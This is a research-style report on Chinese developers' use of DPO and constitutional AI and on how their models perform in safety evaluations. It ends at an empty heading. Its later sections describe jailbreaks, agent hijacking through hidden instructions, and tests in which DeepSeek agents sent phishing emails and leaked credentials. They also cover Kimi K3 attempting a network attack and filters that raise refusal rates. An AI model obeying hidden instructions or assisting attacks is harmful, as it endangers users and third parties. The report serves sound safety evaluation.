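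Rafailov and colleagues also tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In those tests, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, and it matched or improved the quality of summaries and of replies in single-turn dialogue. A developer that applied DPO to a model with 72 billion parameters a year later was extrapolating from models no more than a twelfth of that size.

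### DeepSeek LLM and Qwen2

Baichuan was using DPO to address specific weaknesses by September 2023, four months after the Stanford paper that introduced it. In January 2024, DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek LLM, its first general-purpose model family, described chat models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. A month later, the company published its own method, GRPO.

Alibaba had used PPO for its first Qwen models. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared 14 months after the Stanford paper, describes the switch to DPO. Alibaba trained every Qwen2 chat model with supervised fine-tuning on more than 500,000 examples, followed by two stages of DPO. In the offline stage, the model learned from a preference dataset that Alibaba had prepared in advance. In the online stage, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best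 and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. Alibaba therefore kept the reward model that DPO was designed to make unnecessary. With PPO, it had mixed in pre-training text to limit the alignment tax. For Qwen2, it used its own Online Merging Optimizer instead.

Yang and colleagues at Alibaba aimed for "minimal human annotation" and drew preference data from several sources. Annotators ranked answers from Qwen models of different sizes. For mathematics, Alibaba paired solutions that reached the correct result with solutions that did not. For code, it ran the programs against tests. For instructions with a measurable condition, such as a length limit, a language model wrote a short program to check whether the answer complied. For safety, Alibaba had a model write answers that followed a set of written principles and others that violated them, a technique it credits to Anthropic's constitutional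 AI.

The number of pairs is missing. Chalkidis found no figure for the volume of Qwen's human preference data either.

The published scores do not isolate the effect of DPO either, since they compare finished models. The 72-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2 scored 48.1 on Arena-Hard, an automated test of answers to difficult user requests, compared with 36.1 for its predecessor. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose from 55.8 to 77.6. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to a better pre-trained model and to better post-training data and techniques. The 7-billion-parameter version, which also went through DPO, still fell well behind Meta's Llama 3 at following instructions, and Alibaba proposed to address this with better training data.

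### Qwen2.5 gives DPO a narrower job

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), published five months later, reports that Alibaba used about 150,000 pairs. The model went through them once, after supervised fine-tuning on more than a million examples. To build the pairs, Alibaba had the fine-tuned model answer a new set of questions. Answers that passed Alibaba's automated checks became the preferred answers, and those that failed became the rejected ones. People and programs then reviewed the data.

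These pairs covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning. Alibaba chose DPO for these subjects because they often have a definite right answer that a reward model is bad at recognizing. A reward model may give a high score to a fluent but incorrect proof, while comparing the proof with the known result reveals the error. Cost was therefore not Alibaba's main argument for DPO, and the company still trained a reward model for the next stage.

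The next stage was online reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its reward model was based on six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. Alibaba included the DPO pairs in the reward model's training data, but the harmlessness criterion was part of the GRPO stage, not the DPO stage.

| Goal | Preference pairs for Qwen2 | Treatment in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
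| Mathematics and logic | Correct and incorrect solutions | DPO on checked answers |
| Code | Programs that pass or fail tests | DPO on checked answers |
| Obeying precise instructions, including format | Answers that pass or fail a checking program | DPO on checked answers |
| General helpfulness | Human rankings of answers | Reward model and GRPO |
| Harmlessness | Answers that follow or violate written principles | Reward model and GRPO |

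Alibaba used DPO partly for safety in Qwen2 and almost entirely to improve the product in Qwen2.5, although the algorithm and the citation to Stanford were the same. The rejected answer in a typical Qwen2.5 preference pair is a failed calculation or a program with a bug. Learning to avoid such answers makes the model more capable without teaching it to refuse anything. The use of DPO by Chinese developers is therefore little evidence of their interest in safety without information about what was in the pairs.

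Alibaba reports large gains for Qwen2.5 in these checkable subjects, but DPO can explain only part of them. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the 72-billion-parameter chat model improved from 69.0 to 83.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 32.2 to 55.5 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Alibaba had also increased the pre-training data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, and the corresponding base model, which had not been through DPO or any other post-training, improved from 50.9 to 62.1 on MATH.

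*Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, published the same month as the Qwen2.5 report, shows the method spreading between Chinese developers. 01.AI also ran an offline stage followed by an online one, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model selected the pair to train on. The report cites Stanford for DPO and, for the repeated rounds, two works from 2024, one of which appears to be Alibaba's Qwen2 report. If so, 01.AI got the idea of running DPO in rounds at least partly from a domestic competitor.

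DPO is a clearer case of knowledge crossing borders than RLHF because the DPO loss came from one identifiable paper, which Alibaba and 01.AI both cite. The main components of RLHF were already public before the InstructGPT paper. But the DPO derivation takes half a page and begins with a formula that specialists already knew, so another group might well have found it within a year or two. Companies without it could have used PPO or trained on the best of several answers.

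### COIG-P, a million pairs without human labels

Universities and small companies could use the DPO loss as soon as they had read the paper, but they lacked preference data in Chinese. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fill that gap with a dataset of just over one million preference pairs. Many of the researchers belong to Multimodal Art Projection, an open research community, and some work at the universities of Manchester and Sheffield, so the dataset is hard to classify as Chinese or Western.

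The researchers collected 92,784 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, civil service aptitude tests and existing datasets, some of which they translated from English. Fifteen language models answered each question, including Claude 3.5, several GPT models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. One of eight models, chosen at random for each question, then scored the answers. The researchers avoided letting a model score its own answers. They discarded answers that scored below 5 out of 10 and paired the rest only when their scores differed by at least two points. Postgraduate students checked 240 of the pairs and approved about 91 percent.

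The pairs cover six areas: chat, mathematics, logic, code, fiction and role-play. Chat accounts for 70 percent. Harmlessness was one of the scoring criteria, but safety is not a separate area, even though the paper's full title includes the phrase "alignment with human values".

Wu and colleagues tested the data by training five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on it with DPO. They measured the results on AlignBench, the Chinese test that Zhipu had also used, with GPT-4o as the judge.

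| Model before DPO | Score before | Score after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.90 | 6.02 | 2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 5.35 | 5.47 | 2% |
| Infinity-Instruct, built on Qwen2-7B | 4.96 | 5.37 | 8% |
| Infinity-Instruct, built on Mistral-7B | 3.73 | 3.98 | 7% |
| Infinity-Instruct, built on Llama3-8B | 3.83 | 4.30 | 12% |

The two Qwen models, which Alibaba had already trained on preferences, gained least. An extra 0.12 points out of 10 is a small improvement from a million pairs. GPT-4o also helped write and score the dataset's answers, so it may have given higher scores to models trained on its own answers and ratings. The mix of subjects affected results in ways that are hard to explain. Training on code pairs alone made the Infinity-Instruct model built on Qwen2 slightly worse, and training on fiction pairs alone raised its mathematics score from 4.65 to 5.74.

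Wu and colleagues also trained this model on five other Chinese preference datasets, and four of them lowered its score. One of the four was RLHF-CN, whose full name, "HH RLHF CN", marks it as a Chinese version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It lowered the score from 4.96 to 3.79. This is the most direct evidence available on how well Anthropic's data, once translated, works for aligning a Chinese model, and it is discouraging. But AlignBench tests mathematics, writing, Chinese language and similar skills, not safety, so a model would get no credit for learning to refuse dangerous requests. The lower score therefore does not show that the data failed at its original purpose.

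The comparison also appears to contain a mistake. It gives the COIG-P version of the model a score of 5.47, but that score and all the individual skill scores are identical to those for a different model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, in the main results. The correct score is presumably 5.37, which would still put COIG-P ahead of the next-best dataset, at 5.11, but by a smaller margin.

An earlier version of *COIG-P* (2025) reports that training each model, with β at 0.1, took about 400 GPU hours on A800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is roughly two days on a single server with eight chips. Zhipu's servers and training times imply at least 3,000 GPU hours for PPO on its 32-billion-parameter model. The two figures do not isolate how much computing time DPO saves, because Zhipu's model was about four times as large and the data were different, but they show that a university group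 could run this kind of experiment.

### DPO in 2026

DeepSeek seems to have moved away from DPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) outlines a pipeline that trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The experts are then merged through distillation, in which a single model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that the experts would have assigned. The outline has no DPO stage. It may leave out a minor DPO step, but DPO is no longer as prominent as it was in DeepSeek LLM.

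Without a technical report on the Qwen3.5 models, nobody outside Alibaba can confirm whether the company still uses DPO in its current training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning that relies mainly on these models in one of its parts, still listed the report as forthcoming in November 2026.

Developers elsewhere use DPO regularly. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small Chinese and English model aligned with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and cites both the Stanford and InstructGPT papers. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, still treats DPO as a typical part of post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers also use DPO to reduce or avoid reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) runs two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning because they prepare the model at much lower cost,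 and *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent on about 21,000 preference pairs instead of using online reinforcement learning.

Technical reasons probably explain why DeepSeek came to use DPO less. GRPO doesn't need PPO's value model, so it avoids some of the computation that had made DPO an attractive alternative to PPO. And when a program can check answers, as it could for most of the preference pairs in Qwen2.5, a developer can use the result directly as a reward for each new answer instead of preparing pairs in advance. This argument is weaker for harmlessness, which is harder for a program to check and still requires a human or machine to judge which of two answers is better.

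## Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-V3's scoring of its own answers

A developer can have a language model judge whether an answer is harmless when no program can check this and human labels are slow and expensive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic did this. People write a short list of principles, and a model applies them to its own answers. Two years later DeepSeek wrote that it had used "the constitutional AI approach" in developing V3, the model family on which it built R1. It cited Anthropic's paper but gave few details.

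### One prompt through both phases

Anthropic began with a model it had trained on human feedback solely to be helpful. Such a model goes along with most requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, Anthropic's model recommended a fictitious app.

In the critique phase, Anthropic instructs the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Anthropic then instructs it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises the user against the idea. Anthropic attaches the revised answer to the original question and drops everything in between. The result has the same format as any other question and answer, so the model can criticise and revise it again under a different principle.

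Anthropic wrote 16 principles for this phase, many of them nearly the same, and drew one at random for each revision. It collected four revisions for each of 182,831 hostile prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, adding ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

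In the comparison phase, the fine-tuned model gets the wifi question again and writes two answers. Suppose answer A is a flat refusal, and answer B explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A separate feedback model receives the question, both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Anthropic then takes the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" as its reply. If these are 0.2 and 0.6, the label *q* for answer B is 0.6 divided by their sum, or 0.75.

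In ordinary RLHF, a human label says only which answer won. Here the label also records how sure the feedback model was, and the reward model's loss takes that into account:

$$L = -q \log \sigma(r_B - r_A) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(r_B − r_A) equals *q*. If *q* is 0.75, this happens when B's score is 1.1 points above A's. If *q* is 1, the loss keeps falling as B's score rises further above A's. Anthropic got much better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. It also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before choosing. This made large models better judges, but it also pushed the probabilities they gave each answer close to 0 or 1. Anthropic therefore kept the labels between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the target gap between scores to about 0.4 points.

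The rest of training follows the RLHF procedure. Machine labels replace human ones only for harmlessness. Anthropic mixed its 182,831 machine-labeled comparisons with 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness, and it started from a model already trained with human feedback.

Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of Anthropic's models and judged the constitutional ones less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. The constitutional models also almost never evaded a question. However, the test put the older models at a disadvantage because Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply if both were harmless, whereas the people who had labeled the older models' training data had often rewarded evasion. With too much training, a constitutional model became preachy or padded its answers with reassurances such as "you are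 valid, valued, and cared for".

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

Alibaba had already credited Constitutional AI for Qwen2 before DeepSeek did so for V3. Alibaba used the technique to make safety data, while DeepSeek describes a broader use.

The V3 report of December 2024 describes how the model scored its own answers in one paragraph of section 5.4.2, under the heading "Self-Rewarding". For mathematics and code, DeepSeek could reward the model with fixed rules and test programs. For more general requests, it used V3's own votes on the answers as feedback, and the report cites constitutional AI at this point. The report adds that with "additional constitutional inputs" the model can be optimized "towards the constitutional direction".

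DeepSeek states that it used constitutional AI, which leaves little doubt that it had read Anthropic's paper. But its description matches only the comparison phase, in which a model's judgments replace human ones. DeepSeek does not mention having V3 criticise and revise its answers. It also doesn't list any principles, or say who wrote them or how many there were. It summarizes the approach as combining "supplementary information" with a language model that provides feedback, a description that would fit either a list of ethical rules or a style guide for essays.

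DeepSeek reports V3's scores on RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges answers by having it pick the better of two.

| Judge | Average score | Score on safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one judgment | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six | 89.6 | 89.5 |

Voting helps when a judge's mistakes are partly random, but it cannot remove a bias that affects every vote. If each vote were right 80 percent of the time and the votes were independent, a majority of five would be right 94 percent of the time. V3 gained less than three points from voting, which suggests that it mostly repeats the same mistakes.

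The safety column measures whether V3 can recognize the safer of two answers. A model that can do this may still write the more dangerous answer when a user asks for it, and DeepSeek reports no test of whether V3's own answers are harmless. It claims that the technique had "notable alignment effects" and led to much better results in subjective evaluations, but gives no comparison of V3 with and without it.

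V3 scored far higher than its predecessor V2.5 on two automated tests of open-ended answers: 85.5 against 76.2 on Arena-Hard, and 70.0 against 50.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Self-rewarding may account for only a small part of the difference, because V3 is also almost three times as large as V2.5 and DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of an early R1 model. Both tests use GPT-4-Turbo to judge the general quality of answers. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used AI feedback to make a model harmless. DeepSeek also used AI feedback, but it is unclear whether it did so for that purpose.

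### Reward models that write their own principles

Four months later, researchers from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University wrote more about principles in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They credit constitutional AI with introducing principles for language models, and describe Anthropic's principles as handmade criteria for producing safe data. They wanted a reward model that could judge any kind of answer, including those with no obvious standard of correctness.

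The researchers first tested whether principles help a judge at all. GPT-4o wrote principles for each question and scored the answers by them, and the researchers kept the principles that led it to the right verdict. They then tested two judges, each with no principles, with principles it had written itself, and with the filtered ones. The figures are the percentage of times the judge chose the better answer.

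| Judge and type of question | No principles | Own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, precise instructions | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 (27B), difficult chat | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 (27B), precise instructions | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Judges that wrote their own principles clearly improved in only one of the four cases, while the filtered principles helped in all four. The researchers had used the answer key to choose the filtered principles, which explains part of the gain. But the result gave them a training target: teaching a model to write principles that would pass the filter.

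Their method has two stages. In the first, a model writes principles for a question, uses them to criticise the available answers, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The researchers discard attempts that ranked the wrong answer first, along with questions that the model always gets right, and fine-tune the model on the rest. In the second stage, they use reinforcement learning, and the model receives +1 if its scores put the known best answer first and −1 if they don't.

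This reverses the order of constitutional AI, in which people at Anthropic chose the principles and a model derived preferences from them. Here the preferences come first, from existing datasets, and the model learns to write principles that predict them. If a developer trained the model on preferences for bland answers, it would write principles that favour blandness, even though nobody had written such a rule.

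Once trained, the judge can write several sets of principles for the same question, score the answers under each set, and add up the scores. Suppose three attempts give answer A scores of 7, 5 and 8, and answer B scores of 6, 8 and 4. A wins by 20 to 18, although B scored higher on the second attempt. A small additional model can discard attempts that look unreliable before the judge adds the scores.

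The main version, built on Google's open-weight Gemma 2, averaged 69.9 across several tests with a single judgment. Adding up 32 judgments raised this to 71.0, and discarding the less reliable half raised it to 72.8, slightly above GPT-4o's 71.3. Without principles, the single-judgment score fell to 67.5, so the principles help by a few points. The tests measure agreement with an answer key rather than the safety of a model trained with this judge. Liu and colleagues caution that automatically generated principles may amplify biases when the training data are toxic, and they want people to stay involved in oversight.

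The principles also change with each question, so an outsider cannot find the judge's criteria in any single document. Someone with access to the judge can read the reasons it generates for a particular score, which a conventional reward model does not provide. They would need a large sample of those reasons to work out the judge's general tendencies.

### Rubrics at Moonshot and in DeepSeek-V4

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, also judges its own answers. Moonshot explains on its Kimi website that this is needed because a program can check competition coding, for example, but not a research report. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (Breunig, 2025) describes how Moonshot handled tasks that a program can't check. Moonshot first trained K2 to act as a judge, using a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and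 another copy of K2 compared the answers in pairs against three rubrics (written lists of scoring criteria).

The core rubric covers clarity, relevance, conversational fluency and objectivity. A prescriptive rubric is meant to stop the model from gaming the judge. Under it, an answer may not open by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. Moonshot's staff write the third kind of rubric for particular types of task. Moonshot keeps updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check, hoping that accuracy on those tasks will carry over to subjective judgements. It acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

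Moonshot's method resembles constitutional AI, since a model applies written criteria to pairs of its own answers and its verdicts become rewards. But using language models as judges was common practice by mid-2025, and Moonshot could have taken the idea from dozens of papers, including DeepSeek's. The rubrics also suggest a different purpose from Anthropic's original one. They describe a pleasant and competent writer, and wouldn't help the judge decide whether to answer a question about explosives.

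DeepSeek had extended the approach by June 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company no longer uses conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. It prepares training data with rubrics, and the model that writes the answers also judges them. Reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek reports that the scores are very robust and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can use reasoning where annotations are lacking.

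The description includes no figures to support the claim of robustness. When the same network writes and judges answers, it is likely to have the same blind spots in both roles. COIG-P, the Chinese preference dataset, avoided letting models score their own answers. DeepSeek's human annotations may correct for this problem, but the company does not say how many there are or what they cover.

DeepSeek's explanation of the V4 judge does not cite constitutional AI or use the word "constitutional". Between 2024 and 2026 the company came to rely more on machine judgment but gave less credit for it. Counting only stated use would show Anthropic's influence in V3 but not in V4, even though V4's training may well descend from V3's. But by then DeepSeek had done so much of its own work on reward models that calling the V4 method Anthropic's would be misleading.

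### Who has published a constitution

Anthropic posted the principles from its 2022 experiments to GitHub. In May 2023 it published a constitution for Claude, its commercial model. Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that this constitution draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI followed in May 2024 with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In February 2025 it released a new version into the public domain, so any developer can copy the text.

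No major Chinese developer appears to have published a comparable document for its own models. The closest candidates cover much less:

| Developer | What it has made public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | A statement that its labeling principles were "similar to Claude" | The principles |
| Alibaba | Six criteria for the Qwen2.5 reward model, including harmlessness | What counts as harm, and how to weigh the criteria |
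| DeepSeek | The use of "constitutional inputs" in V3 and rubrics in V4 | A constitution covering the models' general behaviour |
| Moonshot | General rubrics for Kimi K2 | Rules on dangerous or political requests |

Chinese laboratories may well train on written principles that they keep as trade secrets. They may also have a reason for secrecy that Western companies lack, since a complete list would have to cover how the model handles politically sensitive subjects, which would make the list itself sensitive in China.

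### Does the method carry values?

One view is that constitutional AI will train a model towards whatever principles the developer supplies, so a Western laboratory that publishes the method shares a technique but no values. Anthropic's paper partly supports this view. Bai and colleagues write that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, that a wider group of people should develop better ones, and that developers should adapt them to the place where they deploy a model.

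Chinese law determines part of that adaptation. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power, overthrow of the socialist system or division of the country. It also prohibits violent and obscene content and requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy.

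The Measures also regulate training. Under Article 8, providers that label data during development must write clear and specific labeling rules that comply with the Measures, train labelers and check samples of their work. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Chinese law thus treats alignment training as a way to enforce content rules.

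Constitutional AI would suit this purpose well. Suppose a user asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and one answer describes the army killing protesters while another says the topic is unsuitable for discussion. A capable feedback model would pick the first under a principle that favours honesty, but it may well pick the second if the principle is to prefer the answer that better protects social stability and the authority of the state. The loss function, reward model and reinforcement learning are the same in both cases.

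The behaviour of Chinese chatbots shows that some political control works in practice. When DeepSeek's app became popular abroad in January 2025, journalists found that it declined to discuss the 1989 crackdown and repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan. Filters in the app explain part of this, since users sometimes saw an answer appear and then vanish. But R1 gave similarly evasive answers when users ran its open weights on other companies' computers, outside DeepSeek's filters, so at least some of the restrictions were in the model itself. Further training could weaken them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer such questions.

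None of this shows that the restrictions came from constitutional AI. DeepSeek could have produced them with hand-written examples, human labels or selected pre-training text, and it has not explained which methods it used. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Chinese developers can train models to follow official content rules and that nothing in Anthropic's method would prevent them from using it for this.

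The model that judges the answers can bring in values that no one wrote down, so the empty-vessel view goes too far. Anthropic's principle about a wise and ethical person does not define wisdom or ethics, and the feedback model has to fill in the meaning from its training. Caputo compares aligned models to judges, who rely on past decisions when they apply general rules to cases that the lawmakers did not foresee. In a language model, the training data play the part of the past decisions. An American and a Chinese model, given the same principle, could therefore select different answers, particularly on politics. A developer that copies the method but uses its own model as the judge, as DeepSeek did with V3, also brings in the values that model has already learned.

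The best argument for publishing principles as well as methods is that most of the principles aren't about politics. A Chinese company has the same reasons as an American one to keep its chatbot from helping with fraud, encouraging suicide or giving out a stranger's address, and Chinese law requires some of the same restraint. Working out how a model should respond to a worried parent who asks about poisons, or to a novelist who asks about bombs, takes a lot of thought. A published constitution or model specification lets other developers use the results of that work and drop the passages they don't want. A Chinese company would probably drop some of what Anthropic took from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and share information, but it could still keep the guidance on poisons.

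Apart from Baichuan's reference to Claude, there is little evidence so far of this kind of borrowing, and it would be hard to detect as long as Chinese developers keep their principles private.

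## How the resulting models perform in safety tests

Chinese models are still less safe than American ones in some respects, even though their developers have taken up the published methods. When users ask directly about everyday harms such as fraud or self-harm, the better Chinese models do about as well as American ones. They have done much worse against people who try to get round their refusals, and in mid-2026 a leading one still answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. These tests compare finished models, so they cannot show how much any one method improved safety.

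### DeepSeek's own test of R1

In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 report, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. It used six public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as violence, discrimination and scams. One consists of hostile prompts that Anthropic collected while testing its own models and published in 2022, so DeepSeek drew on Anthropic's published work for a safety test as well as for training methods. R1 scored 96.2 percent on that test, and Claude scored 99.7 percent.

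DeepSeek also wrote its own test. Its staff prepared 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o then classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal.

DeepSeek reports results with and without the filter it uses in its own service. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, V3 checks the conversation against 11 written rules, and the service withdraws the answer if it breaks them. These rules are the closest thing to a constitution that DeepSeek has published, although they govern the filter and not the model's training. They cover weapons, self-harm and privacy, require answers to comply with local policies, and forbid explaining how to get around network restrictions.

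| Model | Average safety score, six public benchmarks (%) | Unsafe answers, DeepSeek's questions (%) | Refusals, DeepSeek's questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 93.6 | 9.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 95.3 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.3 | 5.3 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9 | 25.2 | 5.6 |
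| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 95.0 | 8.5 | 27.3 |

Without the filter, R1 has the worst result in both tests. Adding the filter brings it level with the American models or slightly ahead of them, but R1 then refuses far more often.

R1's low average on the public benchmarks comes entirely from HarmBench, where it scored 89.3 percent with the filter and 35.0 without it. On the other five it averaged 96.1, the same as GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributes the low score to HarmBench's copyright questions, where R1, for instance, supplied song lyrics on request. Such failures are fairly harmless, but they cannot explain the results on DeepSeek's own questions. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent of those about illegal activity and 32.5 percent of those about harm to people, more than any other model.

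R1 also did worse than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. The extra training that made R1 better at reasoning did not make it as safe as V3.

DeepSeek chose the questions and had an interest in a good result. The 25.2 percent figure is more credible because it is unflattering. The company advises anyone offering R1 as a service to install a similar filter, but people who download the weights get the model without one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was safer than GPT-4o on DeepSeek's questions, so a Chinese developer using these methods could evidently match at least one leading American model on ordinary harms.

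A Chinese test from seven months earlier is less useful for this comparison. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares R1 and V3 with ten older Chinese models, including Baichuan 2 and ChatGLM3, but with no Western ones. The benchmark used, CHiSafetyBench, covers discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights and the security requirements of particular services. None of the five areas is devoted to weapons or cyberattacks.

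### Tests by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its most recent test, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covered Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network.

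The attack on the network had 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It was less dangerous in this test because it was less skilled, not because it refused. The two institutes had switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability, so the results do not show whether K3 refuses less often than its American competitors. By late October, Wagner and Lindblad had reported in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, that Kimi had curbed its offensive cyber use.

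CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published earlier in July, is a fuller test of Zhipu's safeguards. It covers three kinds of protection, and the model performed very differently on each.

- On 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with a clearly malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 refused most of the time. It still did so when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten long exploit-writing tasks with no openly malicious wording, it never refused.
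- On sensitive questions about biology, it answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones.
- In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while it works for somebody else. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI developed specifically for each model, though not as long as the closed American models.

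CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filter that Zhipu may use in its service. For the safeguard tests, it accessed the American models through commercial services with filters switched on. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and paying for an American model, but it favours the American models as a measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI cautions that Zhipu's own service might give different results and notes that Zhipu published no safeguard results for comparison.

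CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and estimated that the Chinese frontier was about eight months behind the American one in capability. Even with that lag, a permissive Chinese model can help with roughly what the best American models could do eight months earlier.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking on capability and political censorship, but not on how it responds to dangerous requests. Its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese history and politics agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1. Its answers agreed with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

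*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a risk assessment for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes from CAISI's figures that every new generation of Chinese models follows the Party line more closely, but the figures do not support so general a claim. DeepSeek's score in Chinese rose from 9.3 percent for the first R1 to 25.7 percent for the version released four months later. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, which came out after both, scored only about 14 percent, and CAISI warns that the scores in its two reports are not directly comparable.

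CAISI's first evaluation, from September 2025, found the widest gap in safeguards. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details.

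These results seem to contradict DeepSeek's, which appeared in the same month and rated R1 with its filter as safe as American models. They differ mostly because DeepSeek's figures come largely from direct questions, whereas CAISI used a jailbreak. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI also ran the weights locally, which left out DeepSeek's filter. DeepSeek reports that this filter helps most against jailbreaks. The fairest comparison would have been with gpt-oss, because its weights are also open, but CAISI's announcement gives only one combined figure for the American models.

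The gap of 94 to 8 is too large to blame on the choice of questions, although CAISI had a political reason to find fault. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, welcomed the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Remler also cites a separate test in which hidden instructions misled R1 in almost 77 percent of attempts and OpenAI's o1-preview in 27 percent. CAISI later praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which suggests that it reports results that favour Chinese developers when it finds them.

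### Safety that disappeared between model generations

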